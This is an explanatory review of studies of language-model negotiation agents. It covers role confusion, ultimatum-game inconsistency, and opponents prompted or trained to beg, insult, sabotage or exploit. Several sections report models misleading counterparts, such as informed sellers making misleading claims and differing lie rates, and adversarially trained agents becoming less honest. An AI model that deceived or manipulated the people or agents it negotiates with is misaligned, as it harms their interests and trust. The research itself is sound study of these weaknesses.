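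Echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of completed conversations, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations in every setting, while GPT-5 did so in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o's rate varied with the subject, from 58% in car sales to 17% in supply contracts. Size alone did not determine the rate, since the small Llama 3.1 8B echoed in 11.5% of conversations.

Unlike Qwen-7B, most of these models played the correct role at first. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, so a test with short conversations would detect less of it. Customers echoed more than sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more examples of models speaking for businesses than for customers. That would also fit the confused buyers in AmazonHistoryPrice.

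Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average rate only a little, from 37.7% to 32.8%, and more reasoning effort made no difference. In the 2026 tests of sellers with several buyers, by contrast, reasoning greatly reduced below-cost prices in some models. A model can easily recheck a price against a cost on every turn, but a model that has taken on its partner's role may reason carefully towards the wrong goal.

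GPT-4o judged the conversations to produce these figures. It agreed with human reviewers in 91.1% of a sample of 150. Errors of this size matter little for a rate of 70%, but make it hard to tell a rate of 5% from one of 10%.

Telling agents to represent only the customer's interests did not eliminate echoing. Making each agent state its role in a separate field with every message worked better, reducing the rate to 9%. The researchers could not test this on the Gemini models, which included the model that echoed most, so comparing 9% with the overall average would exaggerate the benefit.

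NegotiationArena uses a similar remedy, requiring models to restate their goal on every turn. This can stop a model from forgetting its goal, but it does not correct a misreading, as when GPT-3.5 restated the wrong goal.

### The ultimatum game in two turns and in three

A model can also understand its role throughout a game and still behave inconsistently between games. Bianchi and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with two versions of the ultimatum game, each with ten units to divide. In the two-turn version, which is the classic game, Player 2 can only accept or refuse Player 1's proposal. In the three-turn version, Player 2 can make a counterproposal, and Player 1 has the final choice.

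The standard solution comes from working backwards. On the last turn, a player who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the player who proposes on the turn before can offer one unit and keep nine. The last two turns of the longer game are the same as the two-turn game with the players swapped. Player 2 can therefore turn down Player 1's opening proposal and take nine units, which makes that proposal almost irrelevant.

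Bianchi and colleagues wrote the final proposals themselves, offering from 0 to 10 units, and ran 20 trials for each amount. In the two-turn game, GPT-4 accepted almost every positive offer, even a single unit. In the three-turn game, it accepted less often as the offer got smaller, as if it were judging fairness. The acceptance rate for any one amount is imprecise, since a true rate of about 86% could still produce 20 acceptances in 20 trials, but a steady decline across the amounts is unlikely to be due to chance.

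They suggest that GPT-4 had memorized the answer to the two-turn game. The game and its textbook solution are well known, and GPT-4's private reasoning sometimes mentioned the game by name. If it had learned a rule for this game without the reasoning behind it, it would have had no method to apply when an extra turn made the game unfamiliar.

The experiment fits this explanation but does not establish it, because the extra turn changed more than how familiar the game was. The player who decides starts with nothing in the two-turn game, but in the three-turn game that player held the money at the start and has already made a proposal. It may therefore treat a low offer as an attempt to take its own money. GPT-4 may also have wrongly expected another round, which would make a refusal reasonable. Bianchi and colleagues report that all their models had trouble with the rules about when the game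 ends.

People also refuse unfair offers. Responders rejected 16% of offers in the human experiments that *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses for comparison. So GPT-4's refusals in the longer game are not irrational in themselves, especially since Bianchi and colleagues describe the players' goal as negotiating a split, which does not require players to maximise their money.

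A preference for fair outcomes alone still cannot explain both results, because a player that dislikes receiving one unit out of ten should dislike it just as much in the two-turn game, where GPT-4 accepted it. The preference would have to depend on how the split came about, such as who held the money first. People can have such preferences, but the experiment gives no independent evidence that GPT-4 did. A better test of memorization would keep the two turns but change the story so the game is harder to recognize.

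### When refusing pays

The late-2025 rerun of NegotiationArena by Ríos and colleagues did not repeat the comparison. Bin Tareaf's August 2026 study comes closer, but unlike the earlier experiment, it changes the payoffs so that the best response also changes. The players divide 100 points. In the altered version, a responder that refuses gets 40 points instead of nothing, so it should refuse any offer below 40, whether its goal is money or fairness.

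Bin Tareaf gave twelve models with downloadable weights a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, with 20 games for each amount. Only one model, R1-Distill, changed its behaviour as the new payoffs required. It is a small model and the only one in the group with special training in reasoning. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more.

The other models failed in different ways. Refusing was more attractive in the changed version, and Qwen3-14B moved in the right direction by raising the highest offer it refused from 25 to 33. Qwen2.5-14B lowered its highest refused offer from 33 to 10. Qwen3-8B accepted everything in both versions, so it took 10 points when it could have had 40. Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 refused nearly every offer in the usual version, even though the offers went up to an even split. Neither greed nor fairness explains these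 choices, so they are better evidence of a missing goal than GPT-4's refusals were.

Qwen3-32B's behaviour is less clear. In the altered game, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points respectively. Bin Tareaf attributes this to memory of human experiments, in which people tend to refuse offers of less than about a third. But a model that placed a small value on reaching agreement would do the same.

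Memorization also predicts opposite behaviour in the two studies. Bianchi and colleagues suppose that GPT-4 remembered the textbook solution, which is to accept any positive offer, while Bin Tareaf looks for memories of what people actually do, which is to refuse low offers. A model could have learned both from its training data, so researchers can test whether it memorized the game only if they say in advance which behaviour it should have learned.

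Bin Tareaf tested models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card and turned off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. His results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. R1-Distill's success suggests that reasoning may help with changed payoffs, but one model is too few to separate the effect of reasoning from that of other differences between the models.

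### Larger sums and rescaled prices

Bianchi and colleagues also varied the sum to divide in the ultimatum game. GPT-4, playing first, kept a larger share as the sum grew, reaching almost 79% of $10 billion. They treat this as an inconsistency, because the best strategy for a player who cares only about money does not depend on the size of the sum.

A steady preference could produce the same result. A responder willing to give up at most $30 to punish an unfair split would refuse $21 out of $100 but accept $2.1 billion out of $10 billion, because rejecting the larger offer would cost far more than $30. Bianchi and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in which people behaved similarly, with rejections falling almost to zero as the stakes rose. The GPT-4 result is therefore weak evidence that the model had no stable goal, though it does show that a test with $100 is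 a poor guide to the model's behaviour with much larger sums.

Their experiment with rescaled prices is harder to explain this way. They multiplied the seller's cost, the buyer's value and the buyer's money by the same number. A factor of 100, for example, would raise the cost from 40 to 4,000, the value from 60 to 6,000 and the midpoint from 50 to 5,000. Consistent negotiators would still divide the surplus in the same proportions. Instead, the price fell as a share of the buyer's money, so the buyer did better and the seller worse.

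The game's invented currency, the ZUP, has no known value, so multiplying every amount by 100 could just mean that each ZUP is worth a hundredth as much. A seller told to get the highest price has no reason to concede more because of a change of units. If the amounts were in dollars, the higher stakes might make a seller more anxious to secure a deal.

The models may have been responding to the numbers themselves. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that models are better at handling numbers they saw often in training. Ríos and colleagues found a related habit in Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both tended to open at 50 or another multiple of 5 when they were sellers with costs from 20 to 40. A seller that picks familiar prices will not keep the same proportions when the scale changes. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) also reports an effect of payoff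 size in games about cooperation.

Models are most clearly inconsistent when their behaviour changes with presentation alone, since no preference about money, fairness or risk depends on which option is listed first. Across three games about cooperation and shared conventions, Bin Tareaf found that presenting the same information differently changed behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content, for example by giving a model a selfish personality, did so in 56 of 111. The models were thus mostly sensitive to things that could reasonably matter. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, swapping the order of the two options in the prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

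## How opponents' tactics change the outcome

If a model's behaviour depends on wording, an opponent may be able to influence it by choosing words well. Researchers have tested this by telling one model to beg, insult, sabotage or mislead, and measuring how the negotiation changes. In most of these tests, a sentence or two in the prompt describes the tactic, and the other model has no special instructions.

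### Begging and insulting

In early 2024, Bianchi and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 play all three NegotiationArena games. Player 1 always had the standard prompt. Player 2 had either the same prompt, a "desperate" prompt that told it to fake desperation and beg, or a "cunning" prompt that told it to be sly and to humiliate and insult its opponent. Each pairing played each game 80 times.

Feigned desperation raised Player 2's payoff by up to about 20%. The personas had the clearest effect in the ultimatum game, where Player 1 starts with $100. With the standard prompt, Player 2 almost never got more than half. With the cunning prompt, Player 2 won 82% of the games that had a winner. In one game, it mocked an offer of $50, demanded at least $70 and eventually got $65.

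Yet the cunning player's average payoff was only about $49, much the same as with the standard prompt. The win rate leaves out failed talks, in which both players get nothing, but the average payoff counts them as zero. Suppose the cunning player gets $65 on average when there is a deal, and a quarter of the games fail:

| Player 2's prompt | Deals in 80 games | Player 2's average deal | Player 2's average over all games | Player 1's average over all games |
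|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80 | $49 | $49 | $51 |
| Cunning | 60 | $65 | $48.75 | $26.25 |

These illustrative figures show how a player can win most decided games without earning more. Player 2 gains nothing on average from its insults, while Player 1 loses almost half its payoff.

The personas also changed Player 2's goal. In the ultimatum game, the standard prompt only tells the players to negotiate a split. The cunning prompt also tells the player to get more than its opponent, and the desperate prompt tells it to beg for more dollars. Given the standard prompt, GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that half the money was a very generous first offer and that there was no reason to ask for more. Some of the personas' gains may therefore come from simply asking for more. Bianchi and colleagues did not test a polite player that was also told to seek more money.

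*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial test. It uses the price game with the same limits of 40 and 60, and each side has one of seven personas. Six models, mostly from 2024, played 1,737 rounds. The seller wins if the price is above 50, and the buyer wins if it is below.

| Persona | Win rate as seller | Average price as seller | Win rate as buyer | Average price as buyer |
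|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 56.0 | 63% | 46.4 |
| Cunning | 64% | 55.1 | 62% | 47.0 |
| Selfish | 51% | 51.6 | 55% | 49.0 |
| Desperate | 44% | 47.5 | 61% | 46.7 |
| None | 33% | 47.5 | 48% | 51.0 |
| Cooperative | 16% | 43.9 | 42% | 52.4 |
| Altruistic | 15% | 43.6 | 44% | 52.3 |

The competitive persona, which pushes hard but is not told to deceive, did as well as the cunning one, both as buyer and as seller. This supports the view that ambition accounts for much of the benefit. Acting desperate lowered the price for buyers but did not raise it for sellers. The prompt may partly explain this, because in the example that Jeon and colleagues print, the desperate seller is told to beg in order to spend less, which makes sense only for a buyer.

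The model mattered about as much as the persona. Models playing the seller had win rates ranging from 5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Mistakes that throw a stronger model off

An opponent can also do damage by accident. In one ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered GPT-3.5 a fair split, and GPT-3.5 replied with an impossible exchange of money. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice but worsened its own offer in the process, until it was giving away most of its money and GPT-3.5 accepted. In another game, GPT-3.5 held the $100 and offered Claude 2.1 $30 for $10. Claude 2.1 accepted because the trade seemed fair, although it had no money to give.

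Bianchi and colleagues call this "babysitting" and suggest that a stronger model loses track of its own goal while dealing with a weaker model's errors. They warn that someone could make such errors on purpose to manipulate a model. But they found these cases by reading game logs, did not count them, and did not test deliberate errors. A program that blocked illegal offers before the other side saw them would prevent both examples.

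Abdelnabi and colleagues tested how weaker partners affect negotiations in Scoreable Games. With GPT-4 in all six roles, 81% of games succeeded. The rate fell to 62% when GPT-3.5 played the parties that stood to benefit from the project, and to 50% when it played the company. As the company, GPT-3.5 often proposed a final deal that scored below its own minimum, so the talks failed even if every other party was satisfied. Other parties may also have repeated GPT-3.5's bad proposals.

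### A greedy party or a saboteur among six

Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested deliberate greed and sabotage. They describe each party as choosing the deal that maximises a weighted sum:

value of a deal = (own weight × own score) + the sum of (weight × estimated score) over the other parties

A compromising party gives its own score no more weight than anyone else's and considers only deals above its minimum. A greedy party gives its own score far more weight. A saboteur does too, but it also gives its victim's score a negative weight and values failed talks at more than 100 points, the highest score any deal can give. The prompts describe these weights in words instead of numbers, for example by telling the saboteur not to care about fairness.

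When GPT-4 played a greedy party, its proposals were better for that party but still fairly good for the group. As a saboteur, it made proposals that were good for its own party and bad for the group.

A greedy party could change the final deal without refusing one. In one game, a greedy environmental group offered to support the others on jobs, the grant and compensation in return for the strongest environmental protection. In a published example of a final deal from a game with a greedy party, the company accepted the strictest options on location and environment, both worth nothing to it, and scored 49 points, 6 below its minimum.

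Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated these experiments with two other models. The table gives the share of games that ended in a successful deal.

| Version of the game | GPT-4 (original study) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties compromise | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Environmental group is greedy | 57% | 80% | 95% |
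| Company is greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Two parties that benefit are greedy | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| All parties are greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Saboteur chooses its victim | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Saboteur has a named victim | 58% | 70% | 85% |

In the original study, every change lowered GPT-4's success rate. But each version was played about 20 times, so only the drops with a greedy company or six greedy parties are clearly too large to be due to chance. The company has more influence than the other parties because it writes the final deal.

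The saboteur's effect on success is harder to judge because the rule for success also changed. Normally a deal can leave one party unsatisfied, but with a saboteur it must satisfy all five other parties. When everyone compromised, 33% of deals satisfied all six parties and 81% met the normal rule, so the share that satisfied any given group of five that includes the company and the ministry must lie between those figures. The success rates with a saboteur, 63% and 58%, are also in that range, so they may not represent a drop.

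There is better evidence that a saboteur can hurt its victim. When the saboteur was told to target a particular party, that party's average score from the company's deals fell. The attack worked best when the saboteur's goals matched those of the company and the ministry, because the three then formed a powerful coalition. When the saboteur chose its own victim, the other parties resisted more. Some noted privately that its proposals differed from everyone else's, and they often kept to the majority's preferences.

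Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that models act greedily or maliciously when told to, and that this harms the group. Their data support the first claim. The greedy environmental group scored higher than when it compromised, and the named victim scored lower. The second claim is doubtful if harm means fewer successful deals. Across the two newer models, deals succeeded less often in five of the twelve comparisons with the compromising version, more often in five and equally often in two.

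Chance alone is unlikely to explain the largest of these increases, from 55% to 95% for GPT-4o mini with two greedy parties. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties may concede earlier when one holds firm, but they did not test this. Success fell in all three models only when the company was greedy or when every party was.

The columns are not directly comparable because Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also corrected two errors in the scoring program that could raise the success rate. The original program lowered the company's minimum by 10 points, so it would have counted the 49-point deal as acceptable to the company. It also used an earlier deal if the company's last message contained no valid one.

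They suggest future work could score a model's robustness by its success rate with an adversary present. GPT-4o mini would score higher by that measure with a saboteur (90%) than without one (55%), so a useful score would also have to include the victim's losses.

### Changing the language

Besides insults and threats, the language that players bargain in might also matter. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, ran 4,320 NegotiationArena games between different models in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. For the three Indian languages, they kept the rules in English and added a sentence telling the players to speak and bargain only in the chosen language. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

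In the ultimatum game, players accepted 93% of proposals in English, 88% in Hindi, 87% in Punjabi and 84% in Gujarati. The difference between Hindi and English was not significant. First offers averaged 38 units out of 100 in Punjabi and 43 in English, and the talks took longer in all three Indian languages than in English. However, neither player's average payoff differed significantly from its payoff in English.

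Prices in the buyer-seller game did not differ significantly between languages. Changing the language moved the seller's average gain by about 1 unit, out of a surplus of 20. The choice of model had a much larger effect. In English, GPT-4o gained between 19 and 20 units as the seller, while GPT-3.5 gained less than 1.

In the resource exchange game, players traded about 16 units in English and nearly 19 in each of the other languages. Sinha and colleagues treat this game as cooperative and interpret the extra trade as richer exploration. But trade in this game creates no extra units, so the additional trade was not better bargaining.

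The effect of language on acceptance does not seem to depend on one particular wording of the instruction. Sinha and colleagues repeated the ultimatum game with three other wordings, including one in the target language, and acceptance was again lower in Gujarati and Punjabi. But both players changed language together, so the study cannot show whether one player would gain by switching alone.

### Misleading the other side without profiting

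Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested whether models mislead each other when one side knows more. Two copies of a model bargained over cheap groceries such as rice or soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both sides submitted a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the average of the two prices.

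A worthwhile deal was always possible. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. In some games, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range for its opponent's. In theory, the informed side should get most of the surplus. With all five models, the uninformed side got more:

| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller was informed | Seller's share when only the buyer was informed |
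|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Honesty by the informed side does not explain this result. GPT-5.2, which could see both players' limits, rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful, even against one's own interest). A score of 1 meant making misleading but technically true claims, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. Informed players averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one game, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price.

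The judge also rated credulity, from 0 for ignoring the other side's claims to 4 for trusting them completely. Uninformed players averaged between 2.3 and 2.7, so they were slightly too trusting, but they still got the better price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that this was due to anchoring, with the informed side conceding towards the uninformed side's ambitious opening price. For example, a buyer who knows only that the seller's limit could be as low as $1.20 may open with a bid close to that, even if the real limit is $2.00.

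A buyer can believe what a seller says and still bid low, so a credulity score is a poor measure of how easily an opponent can exploit a model.

When different models played one another, Zhu and colleagues found that the side that lied more tended to win slightly more of the surplus. Even the largest possible gap in lie rates was associated with an extra share of only about 3 percentage points. Some models lied much more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate, for example, was 50% in those negotiations and 23% in negotiations over several issues. Zhu and colleagues suggest that claims about costs or rival offers are harder to check when the two sides discuss only price.

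### Opponents trained to win

Prompting an opponent to play a persona is a weak test of how well a model resists manipulation. The prompt gives the opponent one fixed tactic, while a skilled opponent would try several and keep whatever worked. Training the opponent, or using automated search to find effective tactics, comes closer to how a skilled opponent would behave.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit against an untrained copy of itself. As the buyer, the trained model lowered the average price by 45% of the surplus. As the seller, it raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. The 47% increase put the average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

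Training also lowered the models' honesty scores, by 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. But deceptive wording may not have caused the change in price. In a related experiment, one model learned both roles by playing against itself. In the published example, its messages stayed as polite and bland as before, while its offers went beyond the other side's limit. OG-Narrator, the formula described earlier, also got low prices from ChatGPT by controlling the offers.

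In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched instead for effective sequences of emotions. Before each turn, a program told the buyer to feel one of seven emotions, such as anger. The researchers began with random sequences, kept those that brought the buyer the largest savings in the fewest rounds, and combined and altered them to make new ones. The sellers were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which received no emotional instructions.

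Buyers with the resulting strategies made deals more often, saved more and finished sooner than buyers with one fixed emotion or none. This suggests that varying emotions works better than a fixed persona like Bianchi's desperate player. But angry buyers may also make lower offers, so the sellers may not have been responding to the emotional language.

Training can also help the model under attack. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer on the AmazonHistoryPrice products. The buyer's reward was its share of the surplus, with a penalty of −1 for proposing a price above its budget. A program stopped the seller from going below cost, so the buyer could not learn to profit from that mistake.

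The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which soon led to deadlock. It then learned to persuade the seller, and it remained effective against hostile sellers it had not faced in training. These sellers were models with persona prompts, so the result does not show how the buyer would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

### Trained business students

Zhu and colleagues had business students negotiate with GPT-5 at the end of a university negotiation course. In the first exercise, students sold a property to the model and negotiated only over price. In a balanced set of 68 sessions, GPT-5 won 60.3% of the surplus on average. It did significantly better than the students with or without extra software that helped it track the negotiation and plan its moves.

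All the students were sellers in this exercise, so part of GPT-5's lead could come from an advantage for buyers. Buyers did better than sellers in NegotiationArena's price game, where the final price was usually below the midpoint.

The second exercise was a job negotiation over several issues, with students on both sides. The students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 again had the extra software. Across 40 sessions, the students won 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 won 46.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

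This is better evidence about skilled opponents than any of the persona tests, and GPT-5 did not prove easy to exploit. But the students were practising ordinary negotiation for a course, not looking for the model's weaknesses, and each session was a single negotiation. Someone who dealt with the same shopping agent every week might look for its weaknesses.

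## How similar the models' strategies are

"Limited strategic diversity" can mean that different models bargain alike, that one model bargains the same way whenever it plays the same game, or that a model fails to adapt when its circumstances change, for example when it has a deadline or a rival offer. A model's weaknesses are easier to find if it always bargains the same way. If different models bargain alike, a tactic that beats one may also beat others, which makes it more useful.

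A model can have any one of these properties without the others. If one seller always asks for twice its cost and another always asks for 10% more than its cost, the two differ sharply, but neither varies from game to game or adapts to the buyer. A seller that chose its prices at random would vary a lot without adapting to the buyer.

Bergemann and colleagues write that NegotiationArena shows models "converge on similar negotiation patterns regardless of context". This combines the claim that different models negotiate similarly with the claim that a model negotiates similarly in different contexts. Those experiments used only GPT-4, so they are relevant to the second claim but not the first.

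### Splitting the difference

In early 2024, Bianchi and colleagues ran 100 price games between copies of GPT-4, in which the seller's cost and the buyer's value varied. Each new offer tended to be close to the average of the last two. People often haggle this way too, as other researchers have found in records of online bargaining.

This habit makes the final price depend on the opening price. In the table, every offer after the first two is halfway between the previous two. In the last column, the buyer's first bid also depends on the opening price, because it is halfway between that price and the buyer's private target of 25.

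| Offer | Seller opens at 55 | Seller opens at 70, same first bid | Seller opens at 70, first bid follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's opening price | 55.00 | 70.00 | 70.00 |
| Buyer's first bid | 40.00 | 40.00 | 47.50 |
| Seller | 47.50 | 55.00 | 58.75 |
| Buyer | 43.75 | 47.50 | 53.13 |
| Seller | 45.63 | 51.25 | 55.94 |
| Price the offers approach | 45.00 | 50.00 | 55.00 |

If the opening price is x and the first bid is y, the offers approach (x + 2y)/3. Raising the opening price by 15 therefore raises the final price by 5 if the first bid stays the same, and by 10 if the first bid rises half as much as the opening price. The formula doesn't include either side's reservation price, so a seller with a cost of 20 gets the same price as one with a cost of 40 if the first two offers are the same.

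Bianchi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had learned a bargaining strategy but did not adapt it to the context. They also cite as evidence the over-valued buyer described earlier, which often bid more than the seller had asked.

### How far the opening price sets the final one

In the same 100 games, higher opening prices usually went with higher final prices. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.716, where 1 would mean that both prices ranked the games in the same order. Bianchi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which the opening price influences the final price. But the seller's cost also varied, and a seller with a high cost has reason both to open high and to refuse low prices. Differences in cost could therefore produce some of the correlation even without anchoring.

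Ríos and colleagues repeated the experiment in late 2025 and adjusted for the limits by converting each price to a scale on which 0 is the seller's cost and 1 is the buyer's value. The correlation was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro when each model negotiated with itself.

The adjustment can itself create a correlation between opening and final prices. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every sale closes at 45. The opening price never changes, so it can't explain any difference between games. Yet if the buyer's value is 70, the converted opening and final prices are 0.60 and 0.50 when the cost is 20, and 0.33 and 0.17 when the cost is 40. They rise and fall together only because the cost changes. This matters because the sellers did often open at 50, as noted earlier. A better sign of anchoring in these games is that the final prices were mostly close to the opening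 prices.

Experiments that deliberately vary the opening give clearer evidence. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (February 2026) found that the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did. The ten-term contracts that Cosentino and colleagues studied, described earlier, also closely followed the opening offers.

Liang and Xu found that the strength of this link depends on who opens. In 1,080 of their supply-contract games in which the buyer opened, the first offer was moderately correlated with the final quantity and strongly correlated with the final payment. Both correlations were much weaker in another 1,080 games in which the seller opened. Only the buyers knew the level of demand, and their first offers varied with it. Those offers therefore contained information that should affect the contract, and part of the correlation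 may reflect sensible use of it. The variation also shows that the buyers adapted somewhat to the demand they expected.

### Opening bids near the budget

The early-2024 buyer models in AmazonHistoryPrice also made similar opening offers, at 81% to 100% of their budgets on average. Xia and colleagues compared three of these models with the human buyer mentioned earlier, using 20 products and the same ChatGPT seller.

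| Buyer | Average first bid, as a share of the budget | Deals on 20 products | Total normalized profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 69% | 5 | 1.11 |
| ChatGPT | 91% | 9 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 91% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 8 | −3.95 |

The human averaged a profit of about 0.22 per deal, compared with 0.03 for ChatGPT and GPT-4, though the human figure comes from only five deals.

Models with similar opening bids sometimes bargained differently afterwards. Llama 2 7B opened at 81% of its budget and GPT-4 at 90%, but Llama 2 7B's losses over the full set of products were more than eight times GPT-4's. The two Qwen models' opening bids averaged 100% of their budget, but these models usually took the seller's role by mistake, which probably explains their high bids.

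Buyers' first bids were also similar in the newer tournament that Bergemann and colleagues reported in April 2026. The five models' average first bids were 34% to 40% below the seller's asking price. The models differed much more in the prices they asked as sellers and in how they conceded.

### Fitting a curve to the offers

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared whole sequences of offers from people and models. In the game, a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of a house listed at $240,000. The seller will accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000, so the surplus is $10,000. The human results came from an earlier experiment with the same house. Four small OpenAI models each played 100 games against copies of themselves, once in ordinary language and once exchanging only numbers.

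The researchers fitted this curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape, so the curve describes a negotiator who holds firm, concedes quickly and then holds firm again. The value d is the centre of the curve, b is half the total distance the offers move, a sets their speed, and c sets when they move fastest. For example, a seller whose offers fall from about $235,000 to about $225,000 has a d of $230,000 and a b of $5,000. An older formula with a single number for the shape can describe early or late concessions, but not both a slow start and a slow finish.

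Shah and colleagues derive two measures from the curve:

- Burstiness is a multiplied by b, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations. It is high when a negotiator makes large concessions quickly.
- The Concession-Rigidity Index is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of turns. It is near 1 when the concessions come in a short burst and near 0 when they are spread over the whole negotiation.

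If |a| is 1 and the talks last six turns, the burst takes up 1.32 turns and the index is 0.78. The constant 1.32 is the correct distance between the curve's two sharpest bends. However, the paper's equation for those bends gives the points where offers move at half their top speed, which would make the constant 1.76.

The talks averaged only about five or six turns. A curve with four adjustable values can closely fit almost any sequence that short, so a good fit is weak evidence that negotiators concede in an S shape.

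### People near $230,000, models nearer $225,000

These are the median results for the games in ordinary language. Prices are in thousands of dollars, and the anchor is the centre of the fitted curve.

| Negotiators | Final price | Buyer's anchor | Seller's anchor | Buyer's burstiness | Seller's burstiness | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 230.0 | 230.5 | 229.5 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
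| GPT-4.1-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 228.0 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.008 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 228.5 | 225.0 | 227.5 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 227.0 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 225.0 | 226.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

These anchor numbers can't be negotiators' first offers, though Shah and colleagues also describe the anchor that way. The human buyers' anchor is higher than the human sellers', and buyers who opened above the sellers' price would have had nothing to negotiate.

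As sellers, the models conceded much as people did. They differed from people mainly as buyers, with all four models' offers centred on $225,000. That is the best price a buyer can get without making the seller lose, although Shah and colleagues call such offers a failure to assert value. With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, the typical buyer won the entire surplus.

The rigidity index is misleading for such buyers because it leaves out b, the size of the concessions, so it can't distinguish a buyer that concedes steadily from one that hardly concedes at all. GPT-4.1-mini's score of 0.008 led the researchers to suspect that it was too compliant, but its offers centre on $225,000 and it usually pays that amount, so it looks more like a buyer that hardly concedes.

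Shah and colleagues attribute the human price of $230,000 to both sides recognising the bargaining range. A simpler explanation is that people could have reached that price from the shared description of the house, without inferring the other side's limit. The house has 1,846 square feet, and three similar houses nearby sold for $213,300, $233,600 and $239,600, each about $124 to $125 per square foot. At that rate, this house is worth about $230,000.

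The models look no more repetitive than people from run to run. The middle half of the models' final prices spanned $1,400 to $2,000, compared with $1,000 to $1,700 for people. Without conversation, the gap between models and people was wider, at $1,600 to $2,100 for models and $500 to $900 for people.

The models talked differently from people. Shah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the strategy in each turn, and human annotators reduced the labels to 12 categories. Active listening and empathetic questions made up 30% of the strategies people used but less than 5% of those used by each model. The models also differed from one another. Anchoring with gradual concessions made up 50% of the strategies used by GPT-4.1-nano and 34% of those used by GPT-4o-mini, compared with 18% for people, while the other two models relied more on building rapport and managing expectations.

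*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) covers three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. The models differed in how closely their tactics matched those of people, but all three offered reassurance and shared personal thoughts too rarely.

### Six changes in bargaining power

Shah and colleagues also tested whether the models adapt to their bargaining position. They wrote six scenarios in which one or both sides were strong (good alternatives and plenty of time) or weak (poor alternatives and a need to hurry). For example, the weak seller wants to sell during a recession, and the weak buyer has young children and no other house in view. The reservation prices stayed the same.

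The price should be higher when the seller is strong or the buyer is weak. The table gives median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the models had the description of the house.

| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
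| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Both strong | 230.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both weak | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

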